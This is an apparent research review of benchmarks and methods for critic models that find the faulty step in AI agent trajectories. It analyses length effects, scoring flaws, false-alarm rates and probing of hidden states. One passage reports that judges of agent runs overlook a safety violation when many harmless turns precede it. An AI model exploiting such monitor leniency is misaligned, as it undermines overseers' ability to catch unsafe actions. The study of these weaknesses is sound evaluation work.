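No model found the first mistake in even a third of the software or terminal runs. The models rank differently by domain: Gemini 3.0 Flash is second to last on software runs but trails GPT-5.5 by only about one run out of 541 on terminal runs. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% on the science runs, which average about 12 steps when they contain a mistake, but that is only 24 of 38 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol has since been released, so general-purpose models will probably score higher on Traverse. Scout, a small critic that Rahman and colleagues trained on the same kind of labels, already does better on a held-out part of the data.

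GPT-5.5's score on software runs rises from 21.9% to 48.7% when answers up to three steps off count as correct. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that models can tell roughly where a run goes wrong. But the scores with this tolerance have a flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 reported a mistake in 57.9% of the faulty science runs and called the rest clean, so its score within three steps should be at most 57.9%, yet it is 76.3%. The scoring program probably treats "no mistake" as step −1, the code the annotators used, and counts it as close whenever the real mistake came in the first few steps. This doesn't affect the exact scores, and it should have little effect on software runs, where half of the first mistakes come at step 14 or later.

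The Traverse paper shows other signs of being unfinished. The preprint still contains placeholders, including one for the figure that should show accuracy against length within each domain. It also gives the number of collected runs as 2,620 in one place and 2,518 in another, and the benchmark has 600 software runs although the corpus it was supposedly drawn from has 565. These problems don't show that the scores are wrong, but the exact percentages may change in a later version.

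### Detecting a failure and locating it

On the same Traverse runs, the best F1 for detecting a fault is 69.9% on software (GPT-5.5) and 88.2% on terminal work (Claude Opus 4.6). Rahman and colleagues conclude that knowing whether a run went wrong is far easier than knowing where. Detection has to be at least as easy as localization, because a critic that locates a mistake has also detected it. But comparing 69.9% with the 26.8% for localization exaggerates the models' ability to detect failure, because a critic can get a high F1 without reading the run.

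A critic that calls every software run faulty would get an F1 score of 67.5%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The critic's recall would be 100% because it catches all 306 faulty runs, and its precision would be 51% because 306 of the 600 runs are faulty. Only GPT-5.5 scores higher on software runs. On terminal runs, 75% of which are faulty, calling every run faulty would score 85.7%, and the best model scores 2.5 points higher.

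A critic that flags every run as faulty can still get a high F1, so accuracy is a fairer measure here. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 judged about 64% of the software runs correctly, compared with 51% for calling them all faulty. On terminal runs, Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 81% correctly, compared with 75% for calling them all faulty. These margins are modest. The models score much lower at locating mistakes, but those scores are further above chance, since a blind guess at one step out of about 30 would rarely be right.

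It is also unclear whether the models were supposed to detect failed runs or runs that contain an error. Rahman and colleagues describe the 885 faulty runs as failed but score detection by whether a run contains an error. In their larger corpus, only 779 of the 1,122 runs with a labelled first mistake also failed, so at least 106 of the benchmark's 885 "failed" runs must have solved their task or come from outside that corpus.

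The problem is probably worst for software, where agents solved the task in 72% of the runs where they made a mistake. A critic that sees the tests pass at the end and reports no errors may be right about the outcome, but the scoring counts this as a missed failure. This may partly explain why all six models detect faults less well on software than on terminal runs. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of the deep research runs that ended in a correct answer.

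### Critics that flag too much or too little

Among software runs, GPT-5.5 often flags clean ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 misses most faulty ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of the faulty runs, more than any other model, but its precision was 60.9% because it also flagged about 161 of the 294 clean runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 50 of the clean runs but only 31.7% of the faulty ones.

Low recall also explains much of Claude Opus 4.6's last place in locating mistakes, since a critic can't identify the faulty step in a run it doesn't flag. Dividing its exact accuracy of 7.2% by its recall of 31.7% shows that it identified the right step in about 23% of the faulty runs it flagged. The same calculation gives 27% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore close to GPT-5.5 on flagged runs, although the runs it flagged may have been easier.

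The bias varies with the kind of task, so developers can't assume that a critic's false-alarm rate on one kind will hold on another. On terminal runs, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 92.2% of the faulty runs and about half of the clean ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 97.8% of the faulty runs and about 80% of the clean ones, so its verdicts there carried little information.

Work on individual steps suggests that critique models are too lenient. Fan and colleagues found that both the strongest proprietary model and the strongest open one labelled too many steps correct, often mistaking neutral steps for correct ones. On TELBench's hard runs, 53% of the spans that GPT-5.4 flagged were real errors, but it found only 23% of the errors.

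A critic that flags few steps can still flag many correct runs, because one flagged step is enough to mark a run as faulty. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 2% of correct steps. Clean software runs in Traverse average about 36 steps, so if the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a run of that length is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%, which is close to GPT-5.5's actual rate. In an eight-step run the chance would be about 15%. A critic can therefore raise false alarms on a much larger share of long runs than short ones, even if it is equally accurate on each step.

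About half of the software runs in Traverse are faulty, so precision is higher than it would be for an agent that seldom errs. If only one run in ten contained a mistake and the two models otherwise behaved as they did on Traverse, about 14% of GPT-5.5's flags and 17% of Claude Opus 4.6's would be correct. A developer using either model would spend most of the time checking runs without mistakes, and with Claude Opus 4.6 would still miss two thirds of the mistakes.

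## How accuracy changes as trajectories grow

Critique models usually identify the step containing the error less often in long trajectories than in short ones. It is harder to establish how much of this difference is due to length itself, because a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more steps to choose from, and long trajectories tend to come from different tasks than short ones.

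### Scores by number of steps

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 1,140 runs of LongRCA Bench into five groups by number of steps and scored six methods on each group, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three methods differ only in whether the model reads the log whole, step by step, or by repeatedly halving it. ECHO arranges the log in layers and takes a vote among several analyses. FALAT follows the dependencies between decisions, tool outputs and messages. RCTA is Zhang and colleagues' own retrieval method. The table gives exact step accuracy, with the expected score of a random guess in the last column.

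| Steps in the run | Whole log | Step by step | By halves | ECHO | FALAT | RCTA | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 27.9% | 4.1% | 34.8% | 1.6–5.8% |
| 64–129 | 6.2% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 11.4% | 3.8% | 18.5% | 0.8–1.6% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.6–0.8% |
| 173–220 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 18.6% | 0.5–0.6% |
| 221–728 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 2.4% | 23.6% | 0.2–0.4% |

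Every method did best on the shortest runs. Whole-log reading's accuracy fell from 21.4% to 1.9%, and more than three quarters of that fall came between the first group and the second. After that the scores are uneven. Whole-log reading got 13, 6, 2 and 4 runs right in the four longer groups, so its rise from 0.9% to 1.9% is probably noise. RCTA did better on the longest runs than on those of 64 to 129 steps. When Zhang and colleagues divided the runs into four or six groups instead, RCTA still came first in each, but the shapes of the curves changed. The results are weak evidence about extreme lengths, since 170 of the 212 runs in the last group have 400 steps or fewer.

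Qi and colleagues found a similar decline. The existing methods they tested located the decisive error in 35% to 50% of short runs but in fewer than 15% of the longest. Their own method, TrajDebug, located it in just over 20% of the longest runs.

Truncated prompts may explain part of this decline. When a model was asked directly for the faulty step, each step was cut to 2,048 characters and the whole trajectory was limited to 16,384 tokens. At about four characters per token, that leaves room for 32 steps of the maximum length, while the coding runs average 120 steps. If truncation removed the faulty step or the evidence against it, the model could find the error only by luck.

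Qi and colleagues tested the limit on each step but report no test of the limit on the whole trajectory. Average accuracy fell from 26.0% to 20.0% when they raised the step limit to 4,096 characters, and was 24.7% at 8,192. They suggest that the extra detail may have distracted the models. If the trajectory limit stayed in place, longer steps would also have left room for fewer steps. Still, that limit can't be the only cause, because accuracy also fell for three diagnostic systems that they ran with the official code, from about 41% on the short Who&When runs to between 2% and 10% on the coding runs.

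The newest models also do worse on longer runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on Who&When and scored the short logs from algorithm-generated teams separately from the longer logs from hand-designed teams.

| Model | Right step, short | Right step, long | Right agent, short | Right agent, long |
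|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

The sample is small. Zheng and colleagues don't say how many logs they tested, but all the scores are multiples of 1/63 for the short logs and 1/28 for the long ones, which suggests 63 short logs and 28 long ones. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have found the right step in 7 of the 28 long logs. Its accuracy fell by 26 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by 15 points, which is within its margin of about 22, so its true accuracy may not have fallen. All five models scored lower on the long logs, but they were tested on the same logs, so this is weaker evidence than five separate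 experiments would be.

Four of the five models named the responsible agent more often in the long runs. Zheng and colleagues count the agent as correctly identified if it acts at the predicted step. In a long run each agent acts many times, so a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

### How much a random guess explains

A critic that picks one of T steps at random has a 1/T chance of being right. This chance is 10% for a run of 10 steps, the median in Who&When, and 0.7% for a run of 145 steps, the median in LongRCA Bench. Scores would therefore fall with length even if critics understood long runs as well as short ones.

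To correct for this, suppose a critic really finds the error in a share K of runs and guesses at random in the rest. Its accuracy A is then

A = K + (1 − K)/T, so K = (A − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T).

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA scored 41.8% on Who&When and 24.1% on LongRCA Bench. Calculated from the median trajectory lengths, K is about 35% on Who&When and 24% on LongRCA Bench. Guessing would explain about 6 points of the 18-point gap between the two scores.

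Random guessing explains less of the decline within LongRCA Bench, where even the short runs have quite a few steps. Half of the shortest group have 63 steps and the rest have 10 to 62, so a random guess would be right in 1.6% to 5.8% of them. For whole-log reading, K is between 17% and 20% in this group and below 2% in the longest. Guessing therefore accounts for one to five points of a 19.5-point fall.

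Correcting for guesses also makes only a modest difference for the newest models on Who&When. The short logs average about 9 steps, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time. For the long logs, Zheng and colleagues give an average of 29 steps and Qi and colleagues give 51.6. The higher figure fits the whole dataset's average of 22.2 steps, though the runs that Zheng and colleagues tested may have been shorter. With either figure, the correction reduces GPT-5.6 Sol's fall in accuracy from 26 points to about 22 and Claude Opus 5's from 15 to about 11.

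The formula assumes that a critic either finds the error or has no idea where it is. A critic may instead narrow the log to a few suspicious steps and choose one of them. If those steps always made up the same fraction of the log, accuracy would fall in proportion to 1/T, and the critic would remain the same number of times better than a random guess. The results for whole-log reading in LongRCA Bench are consistent with this. Its accuracy was 4 to 13 times that of a random guess on the shortest runs and 5 to 8 times on the longest. RCTA's advantage over guessing grew, from at most 22 times the accuracy of a guess on the shortest runs to at least 57 times on the longest.

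So random guessing explains either a small part of the fall in accuracy or nearly all of it, depending on how critics reach their answers. We can't tell which from the published scores. The effect on a developer is similar either way, because longer runs leave more steps to check. A critic that narrows a log to a tenth of its steps leaves 5 to check in a run of 50 and 30 in a run of 300.

A critic can also beat random guessing without understanding the run, because errors are more common in some positions than in others. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen 0.5B found the right step in 24% of the short Who&When runs when it read the whole log, while the much larger Qwen 7B found it in 11%. The smaller model may have favoured positions where errors are common. If so, correcting for random guessing gives critics too much credit on short runs.

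### Tasks change along with length

In LongRCA Bench, most of the shortest runs come from different tasks than the longer ones. The website runs and the VitaBench service runs, 285 in total, average fewer than 60 steps and could nearly fill the shortest group of 290. The sharp drop in accuracy after 63 steps therefore occurs roughly where the runs switch from these tasks to travel planning.

Whole-log reading found the right step in 51 of the 285 website and service runs (17.9%) and in 36 of the 855 others (4.2%). Even if length made no difference within each kind of task, the change in the mix of tasks could lower accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Accuracy actually fell by 18 points between the shortest group and all longer runs combined. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn against attributing the drop to length.

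But the change of tasks doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Whole-log reading got 62 answers right in the shortest group, 11 more than on website and service runs of all lengths combined. At least 11 of the 62 must therefore have come from short travel-planning, coding or terminal runs. The method got only 36 right across all 855 runs from those three sources, so their short runs were probably much easier than their long ones.

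Zhang and colleagues also grouped the runs within each source by the number of characters in the log. In travel planning and VitaBench, all six methods were less accurate on the longest third of logs than on the shortest third. The accuracy of whole-log reading fell from 10.1% to 1.3% on travel planning and from 38.9% to 11.1% on VitaBench. On VitaBench, it was already down to 8.3% in the middle third, where logs have about 14,000 to 23,000 characters. That is less than 4,000 words, so accuracy can fall well before a log approaches the limit of what a current model can read.

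The other sources are less informative. Accuracy on the website runs didn't fall steadily as the logs got longer, but two thirds of those logs have between 132,000 and 197,000 characters, so their lengths varied little. On the coding runs, accuracy for four of the six methods stayed below 5% in every group, so it had little room to fall.

Zhang and colleagues grouped the runs of each source by the number of steps after the error, which gave a less consistent pattern than grouping by the amount of text. They didn't group the runs by total number of steps. Even the results for text don't isolate the effect of length. Three different models produced the travel plans, and some may write more than others. A difficult trip may also produce both a longer log and an error that is harder to find.

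Qi and colleagues' scores for each dataset show how much the task matters. The next table averages the scores of the seven models they prompted directly.

| Runs | Mean steps | Average exact step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | 8.7 | 39.8% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 28.7 | 30.0% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 29.3 | 45.7% |
| Who&When, long logs | 51.6 | 18.0% |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 51.8 | 22.3% |
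| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 60.0 | 13.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 119.7 | 14.0% |

Accuracy is generally lower on longer runs, but there are large exceptions. The GAIA and τ²-Bench runs are almost equally long, yet the models scored nearly 16 points higher on τ²-Bench. They also scored higher on τ²-Bench than on the Who&When logs, which have fewer than a third as many steps. The household runs are half as long as the coding runs, but accuracy on them was no higher.

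The τ²-Bench score may be somewhat too high. Before the annotators labelled these runs, Qi and colleagues gave them suggestions from three of the seven models tested. The suggestions from one of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 76.8% of the final labels. It made its suggestions with information about why each run failed, which it didn't have in the test, but the labels may still be biased towards its judgments.

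Labels are also less reliable on long runs. By the same square-root-of-kappa estimate as before, a single annotator would match the label in about 95% of the τ²-Bench runs but only 82% of the coding runs. If the models' scores fell in the same proportion, their average would drop from 45.7% to about 39%. It dropped to 14.0%, so less reliable labels explain only a small part of the decline.

Qi and colleagues also removed the coding runs that people found hardest to label. Of the original 110, they dropped the 24 in which no two of the three annotators chose the same step. Critics would probably have scored even lower on the full set. At least two annotators agreed on the faulty step in 78% of the original runs. The 91.9% in the paper's main text appears, from its appendix, to refer to agreement on the category of the error.

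The much shorter runs in AgentProcessBench show no simple relation between length and accuracy. In Fan and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode scored 49.2% for finding the first error on GAIA runs, which average between 6 and 7 agent steps, and 65.6% on τ²-Bench runs, which average 14.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in thinking mode, was worse at finding the first error in longer runs. It scored 70.4% on HotpotQA, where runs average fewer than 4 agent steps, and 63.6% on τ²-Bench, where they are longer. Yet its accuracy at labelling individual steps rose from 75.8% to 83.4%. A critic can therefore get better at judging steps while getting worse at finding the first error, although these benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their run lengths. Fan and colleagues describe first-error accuracy as independent of a run's length, which is true in that each run counts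 once. But a longer run still gives the critic more chances to make a mistake before it reaches the first error.

None of these comparisons changes length alone. A direct test would take one failed run, add harmless steps to it, and ask the same critic to find the error in both versions. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark called HORIZON that varies task length under controlled conditions, but it is designed to study how agents fail and doesn't measure how well critics locate the errors.

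### Runs that touch many files

An agent repairing a large code repository may need to read and change many files, and the evidence that a step was wrong may be in a file the agent opened much earlier or never opened. The SWE-bench Pro runs in LongRCA Bench are the longest examples of this work, averaging 287 steps. Given the whole log, DeepSeek-V4-Flash located the faulty step in 2 of the 128 runs, or 1.6%. A random guess would be correct in about one of every 250 runs on average.

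With RCTA, the same model found the right step in 38.3% of these runs, RCTA's best result on any of the five sources. So the logs usually contain useful evidence that the model fails to use when it reads the whole log. But RCTA also did worse as the logs grew. It scored 50.0% on the shortest third of the coding logs, 44.2% on the middle third and 20.9% on the longest third, where every log has more than 510,000 characters.

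The 1.6% comes from one model reading very long logs from one team of agents, and scores on two other sets of coding runs are higher. On the SWE-bench Pro runs in TrajErrBench, the seven models that Qi and colleagues prompted directly scored between 7.0% and 17.4%. Those runs are less than half as long as those logs, come from a different agent system and were labelled under different rules. On the software runs in Traverse, which are shorter still, Rahman and colleagues found scores between 7.2% and 26.8%.

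It is also unclear whether the number of files makes these runs harder. The closest comparison is with the Terminal-Bench 2 runs in LongRCA Bench, which came from the same model and team of agents and are almost equally long. Whole-log reading did better on the terminal runs than on the coding runs, finding the right step in 3 of 42 (7.1%). ECHO also did better on the terminal runs, at 21.4% against 7.8%, but RCTA did worse, at 26.2% against 38.3%. The coding logs also contain about 50% more text, so even a consistent difference could have come from the extra text or the type of task.

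Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues report accuracy by the number of files an agent opened or changed. To separate the effect of file count from that of length, researchers would need to compare coding runs that are similar in steps and amount of text but differ in number of files. They could probably do much of this with existing logs by counting the files named in the agents' commands and edits.

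## Why long records mislead a critic

Researchers have proposed several reasons why critics do worse on long runs. The evidence that a step was wrong may appear far from that step, other errors may distract the critic, and the critic may compute information about the error that never reaches its answer. Most of the evidence for these explanations is correlational, and few experiments change one factor alone and measure the effect on the critic.

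Several of these problems can occur in one run, as in an airline booking described by Qi and colleagues. A customer wants to change a reservation and has up to $200 for extras such as business class. Upgrading both flights would cost $408, so the customer asks about upgrading only the outbound flight. At step 25 the agent replies that this would cost $152, within the budget, and offers to do it. The arithmetic is right, but the airline's policy, which was in the agent's instructions from the start, requires all flights in a reservation to be in the same cabin. The system then charges business fares for both flights, and the payment fails. The agent tries other ways to pay, then gives up and transfers the customer to a human.

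### Evidence far from the faulty step

For each decisive error in TrajErrBench, annotators recorded what the error contradicted.

| What the error contradicted | Customer service runs | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| The task's instructions | 52.4% | 73.4% |
| Something earlier in the run, such as a tool's output | 46.3% | 24.1% |
| Something in the same step | 1.3% | 2.5% |

A critic that read only the faulty step would almost never see the contradiction. The exact split between categories is less certain, because annotators often disagreed about which category applied. On the coding runs, two annotators agreed only 52.4% of the time.

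The categories also give the source of the contradicted text but not its distance from the error, which may be only one step. Instructions usually come at the start, and Qi and colleagues found that decisive errors in these runs tend to come in the middle or later, so conflicts with the task probably span much of the record. But instructions are also the easiest distant evidence to supply, since a developer can show them to the critic alongside every step. A contradicting tool output could be anywhere in the record, and the critic has to find it. Comparing critics' accuracy on conflicts with instructions and conflicts with tool outputs would help show how much this search matters.

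The evidence that an agent's belief is mistaken is often in the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, annotated by a language model. In 72% of the runs, the model found an observation or message before the failure that contradicted the mistaken belief, and in 88% of those, no agent had acted on it. In the other 28% of the 95 runs, a critic might need knowledge from outside the run, like the pricing rule in the lodging example. These figures depend on one model's reading of each run, and most of the runs were short, so they don't show that a critic could find the same evidence in a record of several hundred steps.

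A model may still miss the evidence when the whole record fits in its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) makes this point and treats root-cause attribution as a search for scattered evidence.

### Other errors in the same run

A critic can find a real error and still give the wrong answer, because a failed run can contain many errors besides the decisive one. Qi and colleagues had every local error labelled in 50 failed runs. About 28% of the steps were wrong, or 7.62 errors per run. Besides the decisive error, only about two per run persisted to the end, since agents repaired most of the others and a few did no harm. One harmless error was an agent counting four search results as two, when nothing later depended on the count.

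A critic that found every local error and then picked one at random would be right in roughly 13% of runs. If it could also rule out the repaired and harmless errors, it would have about three candidates per run and would be right roughly a third of the time. Working out what happened to each error therefore matters about as much as finding it.

The figure of 7.62 is probably an underestimate, because a step counted as an error only if all three annotators marked it. The annotators agreed moderately on which steps were wrong (Fleiss' kappa 0.54) and less on what became of the errors (0.38). Under the stated rule, a label for what became of an error was kept only if all three agreed, yet all 331 non-decisive errors have one, which is hard to reconcile with such weak agreement. The split between repaired and persistent errors is best read as approximate.

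Qi and colleagues also found more local errors in longer runs, so a critic reading a longer run has more errors to choose from. This finding doesn't show that agents become less reliable as they go on, because longer runs would contain more errors even if agents made mistakes at a constant rate.

In the airline run, TrajDebug detected nine separate errors. The earliest, at step 9, was a flight search that ignored the customer's preferred times, but the next turn still produced a suitable flight. At step 13, the agent left out a $30 insurance fee, which distorted later cost estimates but didn't make the upgrade impossible. The last new error came at step 39, when the agent began retrying a payment that had already failed. The annotators chose step 25, whereas a critic that always chose the earliest error would answer 9 and one that always chose the error nearest the failure would answer 39.

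### Symptoms and sources

Errors also tend to follow one another. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The researchers interpret this as a cascade, in which one mistake leads to the next.

Part of the difference between error rates after wrong and correct steps comes from combining runs of different quality. Of the 2,416 runs in the training data, 1,328 have no wrong steps, which lowers the error rate after correct steps. If errors fell at random within the other runs, a step would still be roughly 2.5 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. The observed ratios are 11 to 14, so errors do cluster within runs. But these clusters could also be independent mistakes that an agent makes in a difficult part of the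 task.

A language model also classified each mistake as a fresh error or a consequence of an earlier one. Fresh errors made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. Some of this decline follows from the definition, because a run's first mistake is always a fresh error and tends to come early. In terminal runs, half of the first mistakes come by about step 7. The classification is also imperfect, with a kappa of 0.64 between two models.

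Over whole runs, about 45% of mistakes are new errors and 55% are consequences of earlier ones, based on adding up the published figures for each type of mistake. Runs with a mistake have 6.4 wrong steps on average, so about three of them are new errors. A critic that ignored every consequence would still have to choose among those three.

Symptoms may be easier to notice than their causes, though. Faulty actions, such as rejected commands and repeated attempts, account for 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of these faulty actions are fresh rather than the result of an earlier mistake. Reasoning faults account for 11% of mistakes, and 69% of those are fresh. A rejected command usually produces an error message, while a false assumption may leave no visible sign. If critics rely on visible signs, they should tend to name steps that come too late. The average errors that Rahman and colleagues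 publish can't confirm this, because they show how far the predicted step is from the labeled one but not whether it comes earlier or later.

How much symptoms matter also depends on which error the critic is asked to find. A critic looking for the first mistake can report the earliest step it judges wrong, so later symptoms won't affect its answer if it recognizes that mistake. If it misses the mistake, it may report a symptom instead. A critic looking for the decisive error has a harder task, because it must decide which of several real errors caused the failure.

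Fan and colleagues suggest that critics score lower on finding the first error than on labelling individual steps because of cascades, in which one error leads to another. Their best model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of runs. Cascades could produce this gap, but so could ordinary mistakes by the critic. A critic that labels each step correctly 81.6% of the time would label two steps in a row correctly only 67% of the time, even if there were no cascades. Fan and colleagues also count every step that depends on an uncorrected error as wrong, so their labels include cascades by definition. Under that rule, 32% to 65% of the steps in failed runs are incorrect, depending on the task set.

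A long series of good steps may mislead critics too. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a study of models that judge agent runs, judges often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end of a run if many successful, harmless turns came before it. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. These observations come from an analysis of judges' errors. To show that the good turns caused the leniency, researchers would have to vary how many came before the same violation.

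### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model may also process the relevant evidence without using it in its answer. Zheng and colleagues used the Who&When logs to look for such unexpressed information in seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

As a language model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Zheng and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish faulty steps from the rest. The probe gives each step a score

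s(x) = w · x̂ + b

where x̂ is the hidden state after standardization, and w and b are learned from labelled runs. The probe's answer is the step with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change. They trained separate probes at two places in every layer, so a model with L layers has 2L probes.

They then tried to bring this information into the model's answer with an intervention they call grafting. It uses attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much it draws on each earlier token. From labelled runs, they identified "locator" heads, whose attention most often falls on the faulty step when the model is about to answer. They also identified "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number the model gives. On a new run, up to five locator heads vote for a step. The program then changes the output z(i) of each writer head i to favour the winning step's number:

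z(i) ← z(i) + β (‖z‖ / ‖v(i)‖) v(i)

Here v(i) is the direction that most increases the model's preference for that number, ‖z‖ is the size of the layer's combined head output, and β sets the strength of the change.

The table gives exact step accuracy, with the best of three prompting methods for each model.

| Model | Prompt, short logs | Probe, short logs | Graft, short logs | Prompt, long logs | Probe, long logs | Graft, long logs |
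|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 1B | 20.6% | 36.5% | 34.9% | 3.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 1B | 14.3% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

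Probing and grafting beat the best prompt for every model on both sets of logs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the error than their outputs show. Saunders and colleagues suspected something similar of models that judged short answers.

But the probes had an advantage in this comparison, because they learned from labelled runs and the prompted models did not. A probe could do well by learning that errors are common at certain positions or in certain agents' messages, without any information about whether a particular step is wrong. Zheng and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier that uses only the position and the agent. Grafting has the same weakness, because they used labels to choose the locator heads. If β is large enough, the model outputs the locators' vote.

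They also don't explain how they chose which of the 2L probes to report. If they took the best score on the test logs, luck could account for much of the result on long logs, because there appear to be only 28 of them. Suppose every probe in a 28-layer model had a true accuracy of 10%. If the 56 probes were independent, the best would most likely get 6 or 7 of the 28 logs right (21% to 25%), which is close to the published scores. Probes in neighbouring layers give similar answers, so the real effect would be smaller. Luck is a less likely explanation for the short logs, because there are more of them and the probes' lead is larger.

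Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw text of the 58 long Who&When logs and found that 26 of the runs ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In those runs, the step labelled as the decisive error may not be what ended the work. This affects all scores on the long logs.

It is unclear whether the result applies to larger models. With ordinary prompting, the best of the newest models did better than any of the small models' probes on both the short and the long logs. Large models might still contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers, but these experiments didn't probe them.

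Information that the models encode but leave out of their answers also doesn't explain why accuracy falls on longer runs. The probes' average accuracy dropped from about 43% on the short logs to 24% on the long ones. If the probes measure the information the models encode about errors, the models also encode less of it for long runs.

### What controlled experiments have isolated

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) provides the clearest controlled evidence on critics that judge a run by its ending. It used a program to insert single faults into correct runs of a simulated customer support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. Its input was identical for the clean runs, which it flagged just as often, so it couldn't have detected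 any of the faults. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of the 100 clean runs.

This isolates one cause, since a critic that reads only the ending can't detect faults that leave no trace in the ending. But Mohammadi measured whether the model detected a fault, not whether it named the right step. Each faulty run also had only one inserted fault, so the model didn't have to choose among several errors.

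Some of the evidence that other errors distract critics is experimental. One stage of TrajDebug discards errors that the agent repaired with little effort or that had no lasting effect. When Qi and colleagues removed this stage, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 46.3% on the customer service runs and from 24.4% to 16.3% on the much longer coding runs. The larger relative loss on the coding runs would fit with distraction being worse in long records, but the difference there is only 7 of 86 runs. The stage also groups repeated signs of the same error, so distraction may not explain the whole drop.

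The studies described here show only correlations for distant evidence, cascades and leniency after good steps. To separate distraction from length, researchers could create two versions of the same failed run, one with extra correct steps and the other with the same number of extra steps containing mistakes that the agent repairs. If the critic's accuracy fell more in the version with repaired mistakes, those mistakes would be misleading the critic beyond any effect of length.

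## Reading the record whole, step by step or by halves

A developer can choose how much of the record a critic reads at once. Zhang, Yin and colleagues published three simple procedures alongside Who&When, which later researchers use as standard comparisons. The critic can read the whole record in one call, read it step by step until it flags an error, or repeatedly choose the half that contains the error.

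### The three procedures

Each procedure starts from the task and a log of n steps. None needs a specially trained model.

| Procedure | What the critic reads in each call | Calls | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | The task and all n steps | 1 | Agent, step and reason |
| Step by step | The task and steps 1 to i | Up to n | First flagged step and reason, or no error |
| Binary search | The task and the range still under suspicion | ⌈log₂ n⌉ | One step |

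In whole-log reading, the critic must name an agent even if it finds no obvious mistake. It apparently also has to count the steps itself, since the entries in the prompt's sample conversation aren't numbered. In the other two procedures, a program keeps track of the position in the log.

Step-by-step reading works as follows:

1. Start with i = 1.
2. Show the critic steps 1 to i and ask whether step i contains an error that could hinder the work.
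3. If it answers yes, stop and return step i and the agent that acted there.
4. If it answers no, add one to i and repeat. If the log runs out, report that no error was found.

Binary search keeps a range that starts as the whole log:

1. Set low = 1 and high = n.
2. Set mid = ⌊(low + high)/2⌋.
3. Show the critic the range and ask which half contains the most critical mistake.
4. For the earlier half, set high = mid. For the later half, set low = mid + 1.
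5. Repeat from the second line until low = high, then return that step and its agent.

The published pseudocode and prompt for binary search differ. In the pseudocode, the critic receives only the earlier half of the range and judges whether it contains the error, while the prompt gives it both halves. In both versions it answers without giving a reason, which may lower its accuracy. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues stopped asking for reasons in the other two procedures, the step accuracy of step-by-step reading fell by 4.4 points.

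### Stopping at the first flag

Step-by-step reading has to get every step before the error right, because one false flag ends the search. If the critic wrongly flags each correct step with probability f, and the error is at step m, the chance of stopping too early is

1 − (1 − f)^(m−1).

Suppose a critic wrongly flags only 2% of correct steps. It stops too early 17% of the time when the error is at step 10 and 63% of the time when it is at step 50. If it recognizes the error 80% of the time when it gets there, it returns the right step in about 67% of runs with the error at step 10 and 30% of runs with the error at step 50. To keep the chance of an early stop below 10% with the error at step 50, the critic could wrongly flag no more than about one correct step in 465.

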